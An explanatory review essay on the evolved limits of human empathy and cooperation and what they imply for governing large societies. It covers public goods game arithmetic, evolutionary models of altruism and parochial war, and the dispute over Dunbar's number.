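# The evolved limits of human empathy, group size and cooperation, and what they imply for large-scale governance

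## Empathy, cooperation and the scale of government

Empathy is the capacity to share, understand and care about what other people feel. People generally feel more empathy for relatives, friends and members of their own group than for strangers, and more for one person in trouble than for many. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain features of the mind by the problems human ancestors faced, usually trace these differences to the small hunter-gatherer bands in which humans lived for most of their history. Some of them, along with some political theorists, conclude that people therefore cope badly with self-government in societies of millions.

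The conclusion matters for how large a political unit should be, how much a state should leave to towns and neighbourhoods, and how far welfare systems and international agreements can rely on goodwill. The evidence comes from models of evolution, studies of primates and small societies, psychological experiments, laboratory games played for money, and the records of real communities. Two related arguments address the same question. One is that people in many small groups are less likely to all make the same mistake than people in one large group. The other is that empathy makes people too cautious to take the risks that innovation needs.

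### The components of empathy

Psychologists use "empathy" for several responses, including emotional contagion (catching another's emotion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's), empathic concern (caring about another's welfare and wanting to help) and perspective taking (working out what another thinks and feels). The psychology paper *Heartfelt empathy?* defines contagion as automatic and perspective taking as conscious. Under its definitions, concern need not involve sharing the other's feeling.

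Training may weaken one component of empathy, emotional contagion, without reducing another, concern for others. In 2007 Jean Decety of the University of Chicago and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 doctors who practise acupuncture and 14 other people as they watched videos of needles pricking people around the mouth. The brain area that registers another person's pain responded in the control group but not in the doctors, according to HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*. Yet the British Psychological Society reported that the doctors scored as just as empathetic as the controls on personality scales. Decety's explanation was that a doctor who shared every patient's pain would be too distressed to help.

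Such separation seems unusual in ordinary life. Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, used a phone app to ask 246 US adults about the previous fifteen minutes, seven times a day for a week. When participants reported empathy, all three components occurred together 75% of the time, and one occurred alone in only 5% of cases. The researchers had taught them the definitions beforehand, which may have encouraged them to report all three. In a later analysis of the same data, *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, Depow and Inzlicht (2025) found that personality measures of empathy explained only 3% to 15% of the variation in people's momentary experiences. This weakens the acupuncture example a little, because a doctor's high score on such a measure is weak evidence that the doctor feels concern while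 inserting a needle.

The distinction matters for government because the components of empathy do not all need the same conditions. A legislator voting on famine relief abroad cannot catch emotion from a column of figures, but can still understand how hunger affects a family and want it to stop.

### Why a trait spread and how it works

Why empathy evolved is a different question from how it works in a person now, as the taste for sugar shows. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) traces that taste to a time when the sweetest things people could get were foods such as fruit, yams and honey. People who ate the sweetest thing available got calories and nutrients, so the taste spread. Someone who reaches for a biscuit today likes sweetness and may know nothing about calories.

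On a similar account, empathy spread because parents who were more sensitive to their offspring's needs gave better care, so more of their offspring survived. *Caring animals and care ethics* sets out this argument and cites reports of emotional contagion in pigs, mice, rats, dogs and chickens, which suggest that empathy is much older than humans. The primatologist Frans de Waal compared empathy to a Russian doll, an image that *The Evolution of Empathy and Women's Precarious Leadership Appointments* reproduces. Contagion is the innermost and oldest layer, concern surrounds it, and perspective taking is the outermost and most recent. But a father who gets up at night for a crying baby does so because the crying distresses him and he cares about the child, not because he is trying to spread his genes.

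Confusing why empathy evolved with how it works now leads to bad inferences. The evolutionary explanation does not imply that people are secretly selfish when they help. A response that spread because it helped relatives may also occur towards strangers, since a photograph of a stranger's child may carry enough of the same cues to trigger it. Only observing living people can settle how far empathy reaches today.

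### Cooperation as a game

The kind of cooperation that concerns government means giving something up to benefit others as well as oneself. Economists study it with the public goods game. In one version, four players receive 10 tokens each. Each player privately decides how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

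If all four players pay in their 10 tokens, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each player ends with 20. If everyone keeps everything, each ends with 10. But if three pay in everything and one pays nothing, the pot of 30 doubles to 60, each player gets a share of 15, and the one who paid nothing ends with 25. Players get back only half of each token they pay in, so a player who cares only about money pays in nothing, whatever the others do.

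The half token is the marginal per capita return, the amount a contributor personally gets back from each unit contributed. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of players, here 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The dilemma exists whenever this return is below 1 and the multiplier is above 1.

If forty people play and the experimenter still doubles the pot, the return on each contributed token falls to 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05, so the contributor loses 0.95 instead of 0.5. Keeping the return at 0.5 requires a multiplier of 20, but full cooperation then gives each player 200 tokens instead of 20. No experiment can enlarge the group while keeping both the private return and the multiplier the same.

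| Players | Multiplier | Return to the contributor per token | Gain to all the others per token | Contributors needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 2 |

The last column gives the number of people who must contribute for contributors to be as well off as if nobody had. In the larger group, a contributor needs nineteen others to contribute if the multiplier is fixed, but only one other if the return is fixed.

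To include empathic concern in the calculation, suppose a player values a gain to any other player at some fraction *w* of the same gain to herself. With *m* for the multiplier and *n* for the number of players, contributing a token is worthwhile to her when *m/n* + *w*(*m* − *m/n*) is greater than 1. In the group of four, *w* must exceed about 0.33. In the group of forty, it must exceed about 0.49 with a doubled pot, but 0.03 is enough with a multiplier of 20. A larger group may therefore need more concern for each person or far less, depending on how the experimenter changes the multiplier. If concern for each person shrinks as the number of people grows, cooperation with a doubled pot becomes harder still. When the experimenter holds the return at 0.5, cooperation becomes harder only if concern for each person shrinks more than thirteenfold, the factor by which the number of other players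 grows (from 3 to 39).

The effect of group size therefore depends on what is held constant as the group grows, and this differs between real goods. When forty households instead of four live behind a flood bank, an hour's work on the bank still protects each household as much as before, so the total benefit is ten times as large, as in the game with a fixed return per person. When forty people instead of four divide the proceeds of a field, each person gets a smaller share of what an hour's work produces, as in the game with a fixed multiplier.

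### The mismatch hypothesis

Li and colleagues describe an evolved mechanism as one that takes cues from the environment, applies a decision rule and produces behaviour. Evolutionary mismatch is the lag that arises when the environment changes faster than the mechanism can adapt. Cues may strengthen, weaken or disappear, or the same behaviour may begin to have different consequences. Sugar is the standard example. The rule that once led people to fruit now leads them to sweets and fizzy drinks.

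Applied to government, the hypothesis is that psychology which evolved for small groups works badly at the scale of modern states. In *Small Groups as the Engines of Cultural Evolution*, Witoszek (2026) argues that trust, coordination, the enforcement of norms and moral commitment evolved in face-to-face groups of roughly 50 to 150 people rather than in anonymous populations. Witoszek suggests that failing democracies and stalled action on the environment may therefore result less from a lack of intelligence or information than from "a growing mismatch between evolved social capacities and the scale" of modern government. The psychologist Mark van Vugt says in VU Amsterdam's *How evolution influences our ability to cooperate* that evolution has given people no "I love everyone" instinct. People can extend the group they call "we" to a whole nation, but this gets harder as the group grows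 and becomes more diverse.

The argument combines the claims that empathy has limits, that evolution set them, that cooperation falls as groups grow, and that government should therefore stay small or find ways to compensate. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim that empathy has limits is well supported. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews work from neuroscience to behavioural economics, finds limits in every component of empathy. Emotional contagion varies with group membership and intimacy, people feel concern more readily for individuals than for groups, and perspective taking often improves understanding without leading people to help. It is less clear how tight these limits are in daily life. In the study by Depow and colleagues, 57% of the opportunities for empathy involved someone very close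 and only 6% a total stranger, but people also spend more of their time with those they know. Once participants had noticed an opportunity, they were not significantly more likely to empathise with a closer person, and they did so only slightly more strongly. Some of the apparent limit on empathy may therefore reflect whom people meet.

Limits on empathy and cooperation need not be inherited, since upbringing, segregation or the habits of news editors could produce the same pattern. Van Vugt, De Vries and Li (2020), who defend the evolutionary mismatch hypothesis, argue in *Nudging evolutionary mismatched behaviors* that a researcher must specify what the mechanism evolved to do, its decision rule and the cues it responds to, and then show that the modern environment has altered the cues or the consequences. For obesity, they can point to diseases that are virtually absent among hunter-gatherers.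 The comparison is harder for politics, since small-scale societies are becoming rare and many have long dealt with modern states. An evolved limit is not necessarily fixed either. If people inherit a rule such as "favour your own group", experience and politics may still determine who belongs to the group.

The claim that cooperation falls as groups grow needs its own evidence, because people cooperate for reasons other than empathy. They may expect others to reciprocate, fear for their reputation or obey a rule that someone enforces. Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, argue that self-interest largely drives people's dealings with non-relatives. They argue that societies kept cooperating as they grew because people devised new rules of exchange and collective action that still gave self-interested individuals a reason to contribute. If they are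 right, the limits of empathy, even if real and evolved, could be a poor guide to the size at which a state stops working.

Applying the idea of mismatch to government also requires a judgement about harm. Li and colleagues hold that a change in cues can establish a mismatch even if nobody is worse off, but anyone arguing for redesigning the state has to show that somebody is. Van Vugt and colleagues argue that voters, who no longer know their leaders personally, fall back on cues such as height and a dominant face, but they concede that it remains open whether such leaders are bad for their followers.

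Even if the harm is granted, defenders disagree about the remedy. *Mass Politics as an Evolutionary Mismatch*, a theoretical paper, takes the strongest position, arguing that mass societies cannot realize the ideal of citizens governing by reasoned deliberation, which the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas proposed. Van Vugt and colleagues instead look for ways to work with evolved psychology, for example by showing households a heat map of their own building to make a distant problem visible. Witoszek disclaims nostalgia for premodern life and wants small cooperative groups nested inside complex societies. Both of these approaches accept large states, and their success depends less on how far empathy reaches than on whether institutions, meaning rules with some means of enforcement, can sustain cooperation beyond that reach.

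## Evolutionary models of why helping is selective and weakens with group size

The claim that evolution set the limits of human empathy rests largely on mathematical models, because nobody can observe empathy evolving in ancestral bands. A typical model describes a population in which some individuals help others and some do not. Each individual has a fitness, which is the number of offspring it can expect to raise to adulthood. Tendencies that raise fitness become more common over the generations. Similar equations describe cultural change, with behaviour spreading by copying instead of birth. Helping lowers the helper's fitness and raises someone else's, so helpers should become rarer unless they receive benefits in return or their help goes disproportionately to other helpers.

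*When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016) reviews the ways this can happen and how well each works as the group grows. Here, an act of help costs the helper C and gives the other group members a total benefit of B.

| Why helping can pay | Helping spreads when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The helper shares in the benefit | the helper's own gain exceeds C | A meerkat that keeps watch also escapes the predator |
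| Others return the help | qB > C, where q is the fraction of the benefit that comes back | A vampire bat feeds a hungry group member, which may feed it later |
| The help goes to other helpers | rB > C, where r is relatedness | A honeybee dies stinging an intruder and saves nestmates that share its genes |

Relatedness (r) is how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's trait. Powers and Lehmann criticize many models for holding the helper's gain, q or r constant as the group grows. These models therefore attribute mass cooperation to mechanisms that would fail in a large group.

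### Gains to the helper

In the public goods game with a fixed multiplier, helpers get back only 1/N of the benefit they add, so the incentive to help shrinks as the group grows. That game assumes linear returns, in which the hundredth helper adds as much as the first. Powers and Lehmann think returns are rarely linear in nature, because a shortage of something else, such as food or space, soon limits what more help can add. A second sentinel, for example, is unlikely to double the chance of spotting a predator. Yeast cells turn sucrose into glucose that their neighbours can use, but in one experiment the growth rate rose only with the 0.15th power of the glucose concentration, so doubling the glucose sped up growth by about 11%. When returns diminish from the start, the helper's own gain falls faster than 1/N, because each extra helper adds less and that smaller benefit is divided among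 more members.

Other tasks succeed only if several individuals help. Bark beetles must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin. A lone beetle achieves nothing, and an extra beetle makes no difference once the swarm has overcome the resin. The incentive to help is therefore strongest in medium-sized groups.

Suppose a task needs three helpers and each other member of the group helps with a probability of 20%. A member's help decides the outcome only if exactly two others help. The chance of that is 4% in a group of three, 30% in a group of ten and about 0.1% in a group of fifty, where enough others nearly always help anyway. If success is worth the same to each member at every group size, a member gains by helping only when success is worth more than about 3.3 times the cost of helping in the group of ten, and about 760 times the cost in the group of fifty.

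However, the group size that best helps cooperation start can differ from the size that best sustains it. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* examines groups that need a fixed number of helpers and shrink until every member must help. Cooperation can then last, because each member's help is decisive once all the others help. In the example above, a group of three has trouble starting to cooperate, but no member gains by stopping once all three help.

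Punishment can also make helping worthwhile if a non-helper loses more by being punished than by helping. Its effect also weakens as groups grow, unless the resources for punishment grow too. A fund of 100 units can impose a penalty of 20 on each of five non-helpers but only 2 on each of fifty. Powers and Lehmann point out that several models and experiments on such funds avoid this problem by applying the entire fund to every non-helper. Larger groups are also harder to monitor, and members who help but don't contribute to punishment do better than those who do. Communities that cooperate on a large scale usually have institutions to deal with these problems.

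### Reciprocity and reputation

Reciprocity is simple between two partners who meet often, because each helps as long as the other does. But it requires remembering what partners did, and Powers and Lehmann expect people's memory to become inadequate quickly as the number of partners grows. In one experiment they cite, people trying to recall whether each of 15 group members had last cooperated were wrong 24% of the time, about as often as if they had forgotten half the answers and guessed those.

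Help that goes to a whole group raises a further difficulty, because a member cannot withhold it from one shirker without withholding it from everyone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem in 1988. Players in their model meet repeatedly and follow rules of the form "help if at least this many of the others helped last time". When groups form at random, the only such rule that can resist invasion once it is common is the strictest, which requires that all the others helped. A more lenient rule lets a member shirk and still receive everyone else's help.

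The strict rule breaks down easily in a large group. Suppose everyone intends to help, but each person fails 5% of the time through error or bad luck. In a group of five, a member sees all four partners help in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of rounds. In a group of fifty, all 49 partners help in only 0.95⁴⁹, or 8%, of rounds. In the other 92%, at least one partner fails to help, and members who see this stop helping under the rule.

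The rule is also hard to establish, because followers gain only when everyone in their group follows it. If one person in ten follows the rule and groups form at random, a follower's chance of being in an all-follower group is one in 10,000 for groups of five and one in 10⁴⁹ for groups of fifty.

Reputation lets people cooperate without having met before, because they can help those known to have helped others. In a 1998 model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, people who help only partners of good standing can avoid being displaced by people who never help if the chance of knowing a partner's standing exceeds C/B, the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, that chance must be above one quarter. When ten randomly chosen members witnessed each act, helping was stable in simulated groups of 20 but became very rare in groups of 100. Gossip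 extends what people know, but in larger groups it passes through more people and picks up errors.

In these models, cooperation depends more directly on how well people know each other's reputations than on how many people there are. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that helping can survive in a group of any size if the error rate in knowing reputations stays constant. Powers and Lehmann reject that assumption as unrealistic, and for word of mouth they are probably right. A written record that anyone can consult comes closer to a constant error rate, which suggests one way institutions might sustain cooperation when gossip can't.

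Accurate information may not be enough to sustain cooperation if people care about their standing in several groups. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, extended the reputation models to people who belong to both a smaller and a larger group. Under a range of realistic conditions, cooperation sustained by reputation in the smaller group undermined cooperation in the larger one. For instance, an official who gives a public contract to a cousin may gain more standing in the family than he loses among the public.

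### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The condition rB > C is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a tendency to help siblings spreads if each act gives the sibling more than twice what the helper loses. The rule does not require anyone to recognise kin. If people tend to stay near where they were born, their neighbours will be related to them to some degree, and indiscriminate help to neighbours will reach other helpers more often than chance would predict.

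Relatedness between neighbours depends on group size and on how much people move. Biologists often use the island model, in which a population consists of many separate groups of N individuals and migrants from other groups replace a fraction m of each group every generation. (Here m is the migration rate, not the multiplier of the public goods game.) Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, approximate relatedness as r = 1/(1 + 2Nm), which holds when groups are large and migration is low. The table uses this formula with a migration rate of 5%, and its figure for N = 10 is rough because the group is so small.

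| Group size N | Relatedness r | Total benefit needed per unit of cost | Benefit weighted by r if every other member gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 11 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 9.9 |

The third column shows the usual argument against altruism in large groups. When an act helps only one neighbour, that neighbour must gain eleven times what the helper loses in a group of a hundred, and 101 times as much in a group of a thousand. The last column applies to goods like the flood bank, whose value to each person does not shrink as more people share them. As the group grows, relatedness falls but the number of beneficiaries rises, so the benefit weighted by relatedness levels off near 10. Low relatedness alone therefore does not rule out altruism in large groups.

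Both columns ignore competition between relatives, however. In 1992 Peter Taylor analysed a population whose groups always stay the same size. Altruists increase the number of offspring born in their group but not the number of places for them, so the additional young crowd out one another and the helper's own relatives. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) shows that the benefit of helping then cancels out. The only remaining advantage is that altruists have fewer young themselves, which leaves more room for their neighbours and offsets part of the cost. Altruism therefore declines whenever relatedness is below 1, however large the benefit.

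Taylor's assumption that group size is fixed is an extreme case. In Schonmann and Boyd's model, a group that cooperates can grow for a while, and altruism spreads in a public goods game when r(b − k(b − c)) > c. Here c is the cost of an act, b is its total benefit to the group, and k runs from 0, when crowding has no effect, towards 1, when crowding quickly returns each group to its usual size. The condition reduces to Hamilton's rule at k = 0 and to rc > c, which can never hold, at k = 1.

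Suppose an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises the group's total fitness by 20, in a group of 100 where relatedness is 0.09. Without crowding, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 1.8, which exceeds the loss of 1, so altruism spreads. With crowding at k = 0.5, the weighted benefit falls to about 0.95 and altruism dies out. A helpful group's ability to expand, take new land or send out colonists may therefore matter as much as its size.

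Altruism can persist in large groups when relatedness stays high, as it does in ant colonies. A colony may contain thousands of workers, but they are all offspring of one or a few queens, so relatedness stays roughly constant as the colony grows. The group size (N) that matters here is the number of individuals that reproduce. Human cities have no equivalent, so Powers and Lehmann conclude that mass cooperation has fundamentally different causes in insects and humans.

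### Relatedness as a way to start reciprocity

Even weak relatedness can help reciprocity get started, because it makes the first cooperators more likely to meet. Boyd and colleagues argue that the 1988 model understated this effect because it treated each group member's chance of sharing a cooperator's trait as independent of the others'. In real populations, if one neighbour shares the trait, other neighbours are more likely to share it too, so groups with several cooperators form more often than the model assumed.

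Their revised model places bands of 10 to 50 people inside ethnolinguistic groups of several hundred to a few thousand, whose members share a language and mostly marry one another. In bands of ten, a rule of cooperating if at least three members do can spread even at fairly low relatedness, if people interact more than about a hundred times. That many interactions is plausible for sharing food but less so for fighting wars. A rule that requires eight cooperators out of ten needs relatedness near 0.1 and about a hundred interactions to spread. In bands of forty, a rule that requires 32 cooperators cannot spread under any plausible conditions.

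Schonmann and Boyd later reduced the problem to a formula for large groups. When an early loss and a later gain are similar in size, the number of rounds needed is roughly (1 − θ)^(1 − 1/r) − 1, where θ is the fraction of the group that must cooperate and r is relatedness. At a relatedness of 0.07, a rule that requires a fifth of the group to cooperate needs about 18 rounds, while one that requires half needs about 10,000. Group size is not in the formula but affects the result through relatedness.

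The conclusion therefore depends heavily on relatedness within groups, which researchers dispute. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates for the ethnolinguistic groups of living foragers, about 0.07 and about 0.01. For a rule that requires a tenth of the group, the formula gives about 3 rounds with the higher estimate, so this kind of cooperation would have spread easily, and about 34,000 with the lower, so it would not have spread at all.

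Culture might loosen the limit, since people can acquire a trait from many others besides their parents. If everyone in a group copies a prestigious leader, they all share the leader's trait, and relatedness no longer falls with group size. Powers and Lehmann accept the mathematics but doubt that people copy a habit so blindly when it leaves them worse off. They also note that conformity, or copying whatever is most common, can preserve cooperation in a group where it already prevails but works against it where it is rare.

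Models of imitation disagree about how group size affects cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, simulated public goods games in overlapping groups whose members copied successful individuals, successful groups or both. Cooperation had its greatest advantage in middle-sized groups, and copying successful groups helped it most. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, let players opt out of the game for a fixed payoff and copy only members of their own population. Above a certain minimum, the number of players in each game did not affect whether cooperation settled at a steady level. The two models rest on different assumptions and give different results, so no general law of group size follows from the mathematics.

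### Models of empathy itself

Most of these models cover acts of help but not the feelings behind them. *Social Context and the Evolution of Empathy* tries to model empathy by defining it as cooperation that depends on social closeness. Each simulated individual has two sets of contacts, the people it trades with and the people it knows and learns from. Its strategy is a number called the empathic range. An individual with range 0 helps nobody, one with range 1 helps only trading partners it knows, and one with range 2 also helps trading partners its acquaintances know. After each round of trading, one individual copies the strategy of someone it knows, favoring those who are doing well.

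In one set of simulations, 100 individuals each had four trading partners and four acquaintances, half the trading partners were also acquaintances, and recipients of help gained six times what helpers gave up. Strategies with a range of up to 3 spread more often than expected by chance, and fitness tended to fall as the range widened. Individuals with a range of 5, who helped nearly everyone, did worst. A narrow range has an advantage because individuals copy their acquaintances, so help given to an acquaintance is more likely to reach someone who helps in turn.

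When none of the trading partners were acquaintances, individuals with range 1 still had their helping strategy but never helped, because they no longer met anyone who triggered it. This resembles the mismatch hypothesis, except that the simulated population stayed the same size while the share of dealings between strangers changed. The difference matters for government because, in this model, a large society in which people mostly deal with those they know would keep more cooperation than a small one that trades with outsiders. But the model assumes that helping depends on distance, so it cannot be used to judge how well a strategy that responded to need would do.

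Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, model a different component, perspective taking, without including closeness. People in the model help those with a good reputation, but may disagree about who has one. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks badly of him, while Clara thinks well of him. If Clara judges the refusal from her own point of view, she thinks worse of Anna and may later refuse to help her, so refusals spread. If Clara judges it from Anna's point of view, she can see it as justified.

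Under three of the four social norms that Radzvilavicius and colleagues studied, cooperation took hold from a wider range of starting conditions when observers more often took the view of the person they were judging. The fourth norm ignores the recipient's reputation, so perspective taking made no difference. Perspective taking could also spread as individuals copied those who did well. These results are a reason to doubt that every form of empathy must be narrow. But the model assumes that each individual keeps an opinion of every other, and that observers can find out what one individual thinks of another. Powers and Lehmann's objection about memory and information applies to both assumptions.

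### Parochial altruism and war

Closeness explains why people might favour their acquaintances, but not why they are hostile to outsiders. Hostility looks wasteful in evolutionary terms because it risks injury and gives up trade. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, propose that hostility and altruism evolved together because each made the other advantageous. Parochial altruism is their term for making personal sacrifices to help one's own group by acting against outsiders.

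Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, each representing about 78 people once other generations are included. Every individual carries two hypothetical genes. One makes its bearer an altruist or not, and the other makes its bearer parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. The combinations give four types:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Pays for the public good and fights outsiders | Pays for the public good and trades with outsiders |
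| Non-altruist | Pays nothing, is hostile to outsiders, but will not fight | Pays nothing and trades with outsiders |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a public good worth 0.02, which is split among all 26 group members, so it gets back less than a tenth of what it gave up. When neighbouring groups meet peacefully, tolerant individuals gain from each tolerant member of the other group. Within any group, tolerant non-altruists therefore do best and parochial altruists do worst.

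War can reverse this. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation in which two groups are more likely to have a hostile meeting when they have fewer tolerant members. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, so shares of 60% and 40% give a 20% chance of war. The stronger group then wins 60% of the time, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Each parochial altruist on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the stronger group wins, each remaining member of the losing group has a 50% chance of being killed, and the winners' offspring replace the dead. After every generation, a quarter of each group migrates at random. The simulation starts with only tolerant non-altruists and runs for 50,000 generations.

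The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two regimes. In the peaceful one, about 4% of individuals were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation. The population could switch between the two in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could last without the other, because a group gained an advantage in war only from members who were both hostile to outsiders and willing to risk their lives for the group.

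A parochial altruist would have had more offspring if it had been almost any other type, even though its group would then have been more likely to be defeated. The type survived because groups with many parochial altruists mostly fought and beat groups with few, so the gains from victory went disproportionately to other parochial altruists. In terms of Hamilton's rule, war raised relatedness by directing the benefits of altruism towards other altruists. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, which reduced both war and parochial altruism.

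Critics have questioned whether ancestral wars were common and destructive enough for this to work. Choi and Bowles reply that the warlike regime in their model requires less than a third of the war deaths they estimate from archaeology and studies of recent small societies. But the result also requires winners to kill many of the losers and refill their territory. Powers and Lehmann note that researchers still dispute how far hunter-gatherer warfare met such assumptions, and they contrast Bowles's later work with a 2013 study by Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg.

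The 25% migration rate comes from observed movements of hunter-gatherers, and this high rate is a demanding test because migration works against parochial altruism. But the simulated migrants choose their new group at random, even if it has just fought their own, which raises another doubt about the model. Boyd and colleagues describe members of different bands mixing peacefully and often changing bands, while keeping more apart from other ethnolinguistic groups. They add that some anthropologists doubt whether even those larger groups had sharp boundaries. If ancestral groups were so open, an individual would often have had no clear enemy to fight.

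*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of a book by Boyd, reports that many forager groups were not small and closely related, and that large-scale cooperation with non-kin has been common throughout the history of the species. If this is right, it weakens the idea that cooperation among strangers today is a misfiring of instincts that evolved for life among relatives.

A model establishes only what follows from its assumptions, so none of these objections shows an error in the simulation. Choi and Bowles showed that natural selection could favour people who risk their lives for unrelated members of their group, but not that it did. They say there is no evidence for the two genes, and that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override parochialism. A cultural version of the same process, in which children learn whom to help and whom to fight, would have quite different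 implications for government, since a society could change what it teaches.

The simulation predicts that most people in a population shaped by war will be both generous to their own group and hostile to others. Experimenters can test this in living people.

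## Evidence from primates, foragers and small communities

The evolutionary models depend on how large, closed and hostile ancestral human groups were. Researchers infer this from other primates, recent hunter-gatherers and historical records of small communities.

### Dunbar's number

The best-known estimate of natural human group size is about 150, often called Dunbar's number. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans* (1993), the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar started from the idea that living in a large group takes brainpower because each animal must track its relationships with the others. He compared average group size with the neocortex ratio across 36 primate genera (sets of closely related species). The neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. It accounted for 76%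 of the variation in group size.

The best-fitting line was log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log R, or roughly N = 1.24 × R^3.389, where N is group size and R is the neocortex ratio. A human brain has about 1,006 cubic centimetres of neocortex and 245 of other tissue, so R is about 4.1 and the predicted group size is about 148. This extends the line well beyond the data, since the human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians frown on such extrapolation, and gave a 95% interval of 100 to 231.

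Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size. In reports on hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, camps averaged 38 people, clans or villages 148, and tribes 1,155. He argued that the clan or village was also the right kind of group, because its members knew one another personally. But he had accurate counts at this level for only nine societies, and he checked whether any level matched the prediction instead of naming one in advance. A society with several nested levels has a fair chance of having one in the predicted range of 100 to 231 people.

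Later evidence comes from personal networks, the people an individual keeps in touch with. Dunbar (2020), in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, collected estimates from Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding guest lists and Facebook. They ranged from 78 to 250 people and averaged 154. Estimates for communities, including English villages in the eleventh-century Domesday Book, averaged 158. These averages combine different kinds of count. For example, the Christmas card figure includes everyone in each household that received a card, while the phone figures include only people the caller rang.

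Dunbar attributes the limit partly to time. Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming one another, and species that live in larger groups spend more of the day on it. At the rate he found, a group of 148 would need to groom for 42% of the day, while primates seem unable to spare more than about 20%. He proposed that language evolved as a less time-consuming substitute, since a person can talk to several people at once and while working.

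Friendships take time to maintain. Dunbar (2025), in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, describes layers of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, each including the smaller ones. To keep a relationship stable, people need contact at least once a week in the layer of 5, once a month in the layer of 15 and once a year in the layer of 150. People also have about 350 acquaintances outside these layers, and their dealings with them are more transactional.

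### The dispute over the calculation

In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the primate calculation with more species and newer methods. These methods adjust for shared ancestry, which makes closely related species resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence. Bayesian models gave human group sizes of 69 to 109, depending on the brain measure, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520. Generalized least squares gave 16 to 42, with 95% intervals running from 2 to 336. These intervals are wide enough to fit almost any small society.

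Lindenfors and colleagues also objected that such a calculation estimates an average, not an upper limit. Dunbar had partly answered this in 1993, arguing that primate groups grow until they split, so the largest group on record is probably about to split and the average is a better guide to the size the animals can sustain. That is reasonable for monkeys, but it still gives only a typical size, and people who live in groups of 150 on average may cooperate well in groups of 300.

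In The Conversation's *Dunbar's number*, Dunbar replied that the critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares assumes that the brain measurements contain no error. If they do contain error, the fitted line is too flat, and its predictions are furthest off at the far end, where humans are. On the same data, ordinary least squares predicted a group of 71, while his original method, reduced major axis regression, predicted 158.

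Dunbar's longer reply, *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, adds that primates fall into four "grades", each with a steeper line than primates as a whole. The line for the apes' grade predicts a human group size of 152. This is weaker support than it appears, because Dunbar describes that grade as including humans, so the human figure seems to have helped set the line. His equation for apes alone gives about 140 for a neocortex ratio of 4.1, which is still close but rests on only four genera.

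The critics replied in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* (The Conversation) that Dunbar's preferred regression overcorrects the slope and that his grades don't account for how species are related. When they applied that regression to their own data, it gave a human group size of 290, or 404 with only monkeys and apes.

| Source | Method | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993 | Reduced major axis, 36 genera | 148 | 100–231 |
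| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian models | 69–109 | 4–520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Generalized least squares | 16–42 | 2–336 |
| Dunbar, longer reply | Least squares, apes' grade only | 152 | 100–228 |
| Critics in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| Critics in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

The two sides also disagree about which interval to use. The narrow interval shows how precisely the data fix the average group size for all species with a given brain, while the wider one shows where a single new species is likely to fall. Dunbar defends the narrow interval because he wants the mean for humans. But each point in the regression is already the mean of a species or genus, and humans are one new point, so the wider interval is the relevant one. Dunbar's own figures for ordinary least squares give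 a range of 26 to 246 for the wider interval and 56 to 122 for the narrow one.

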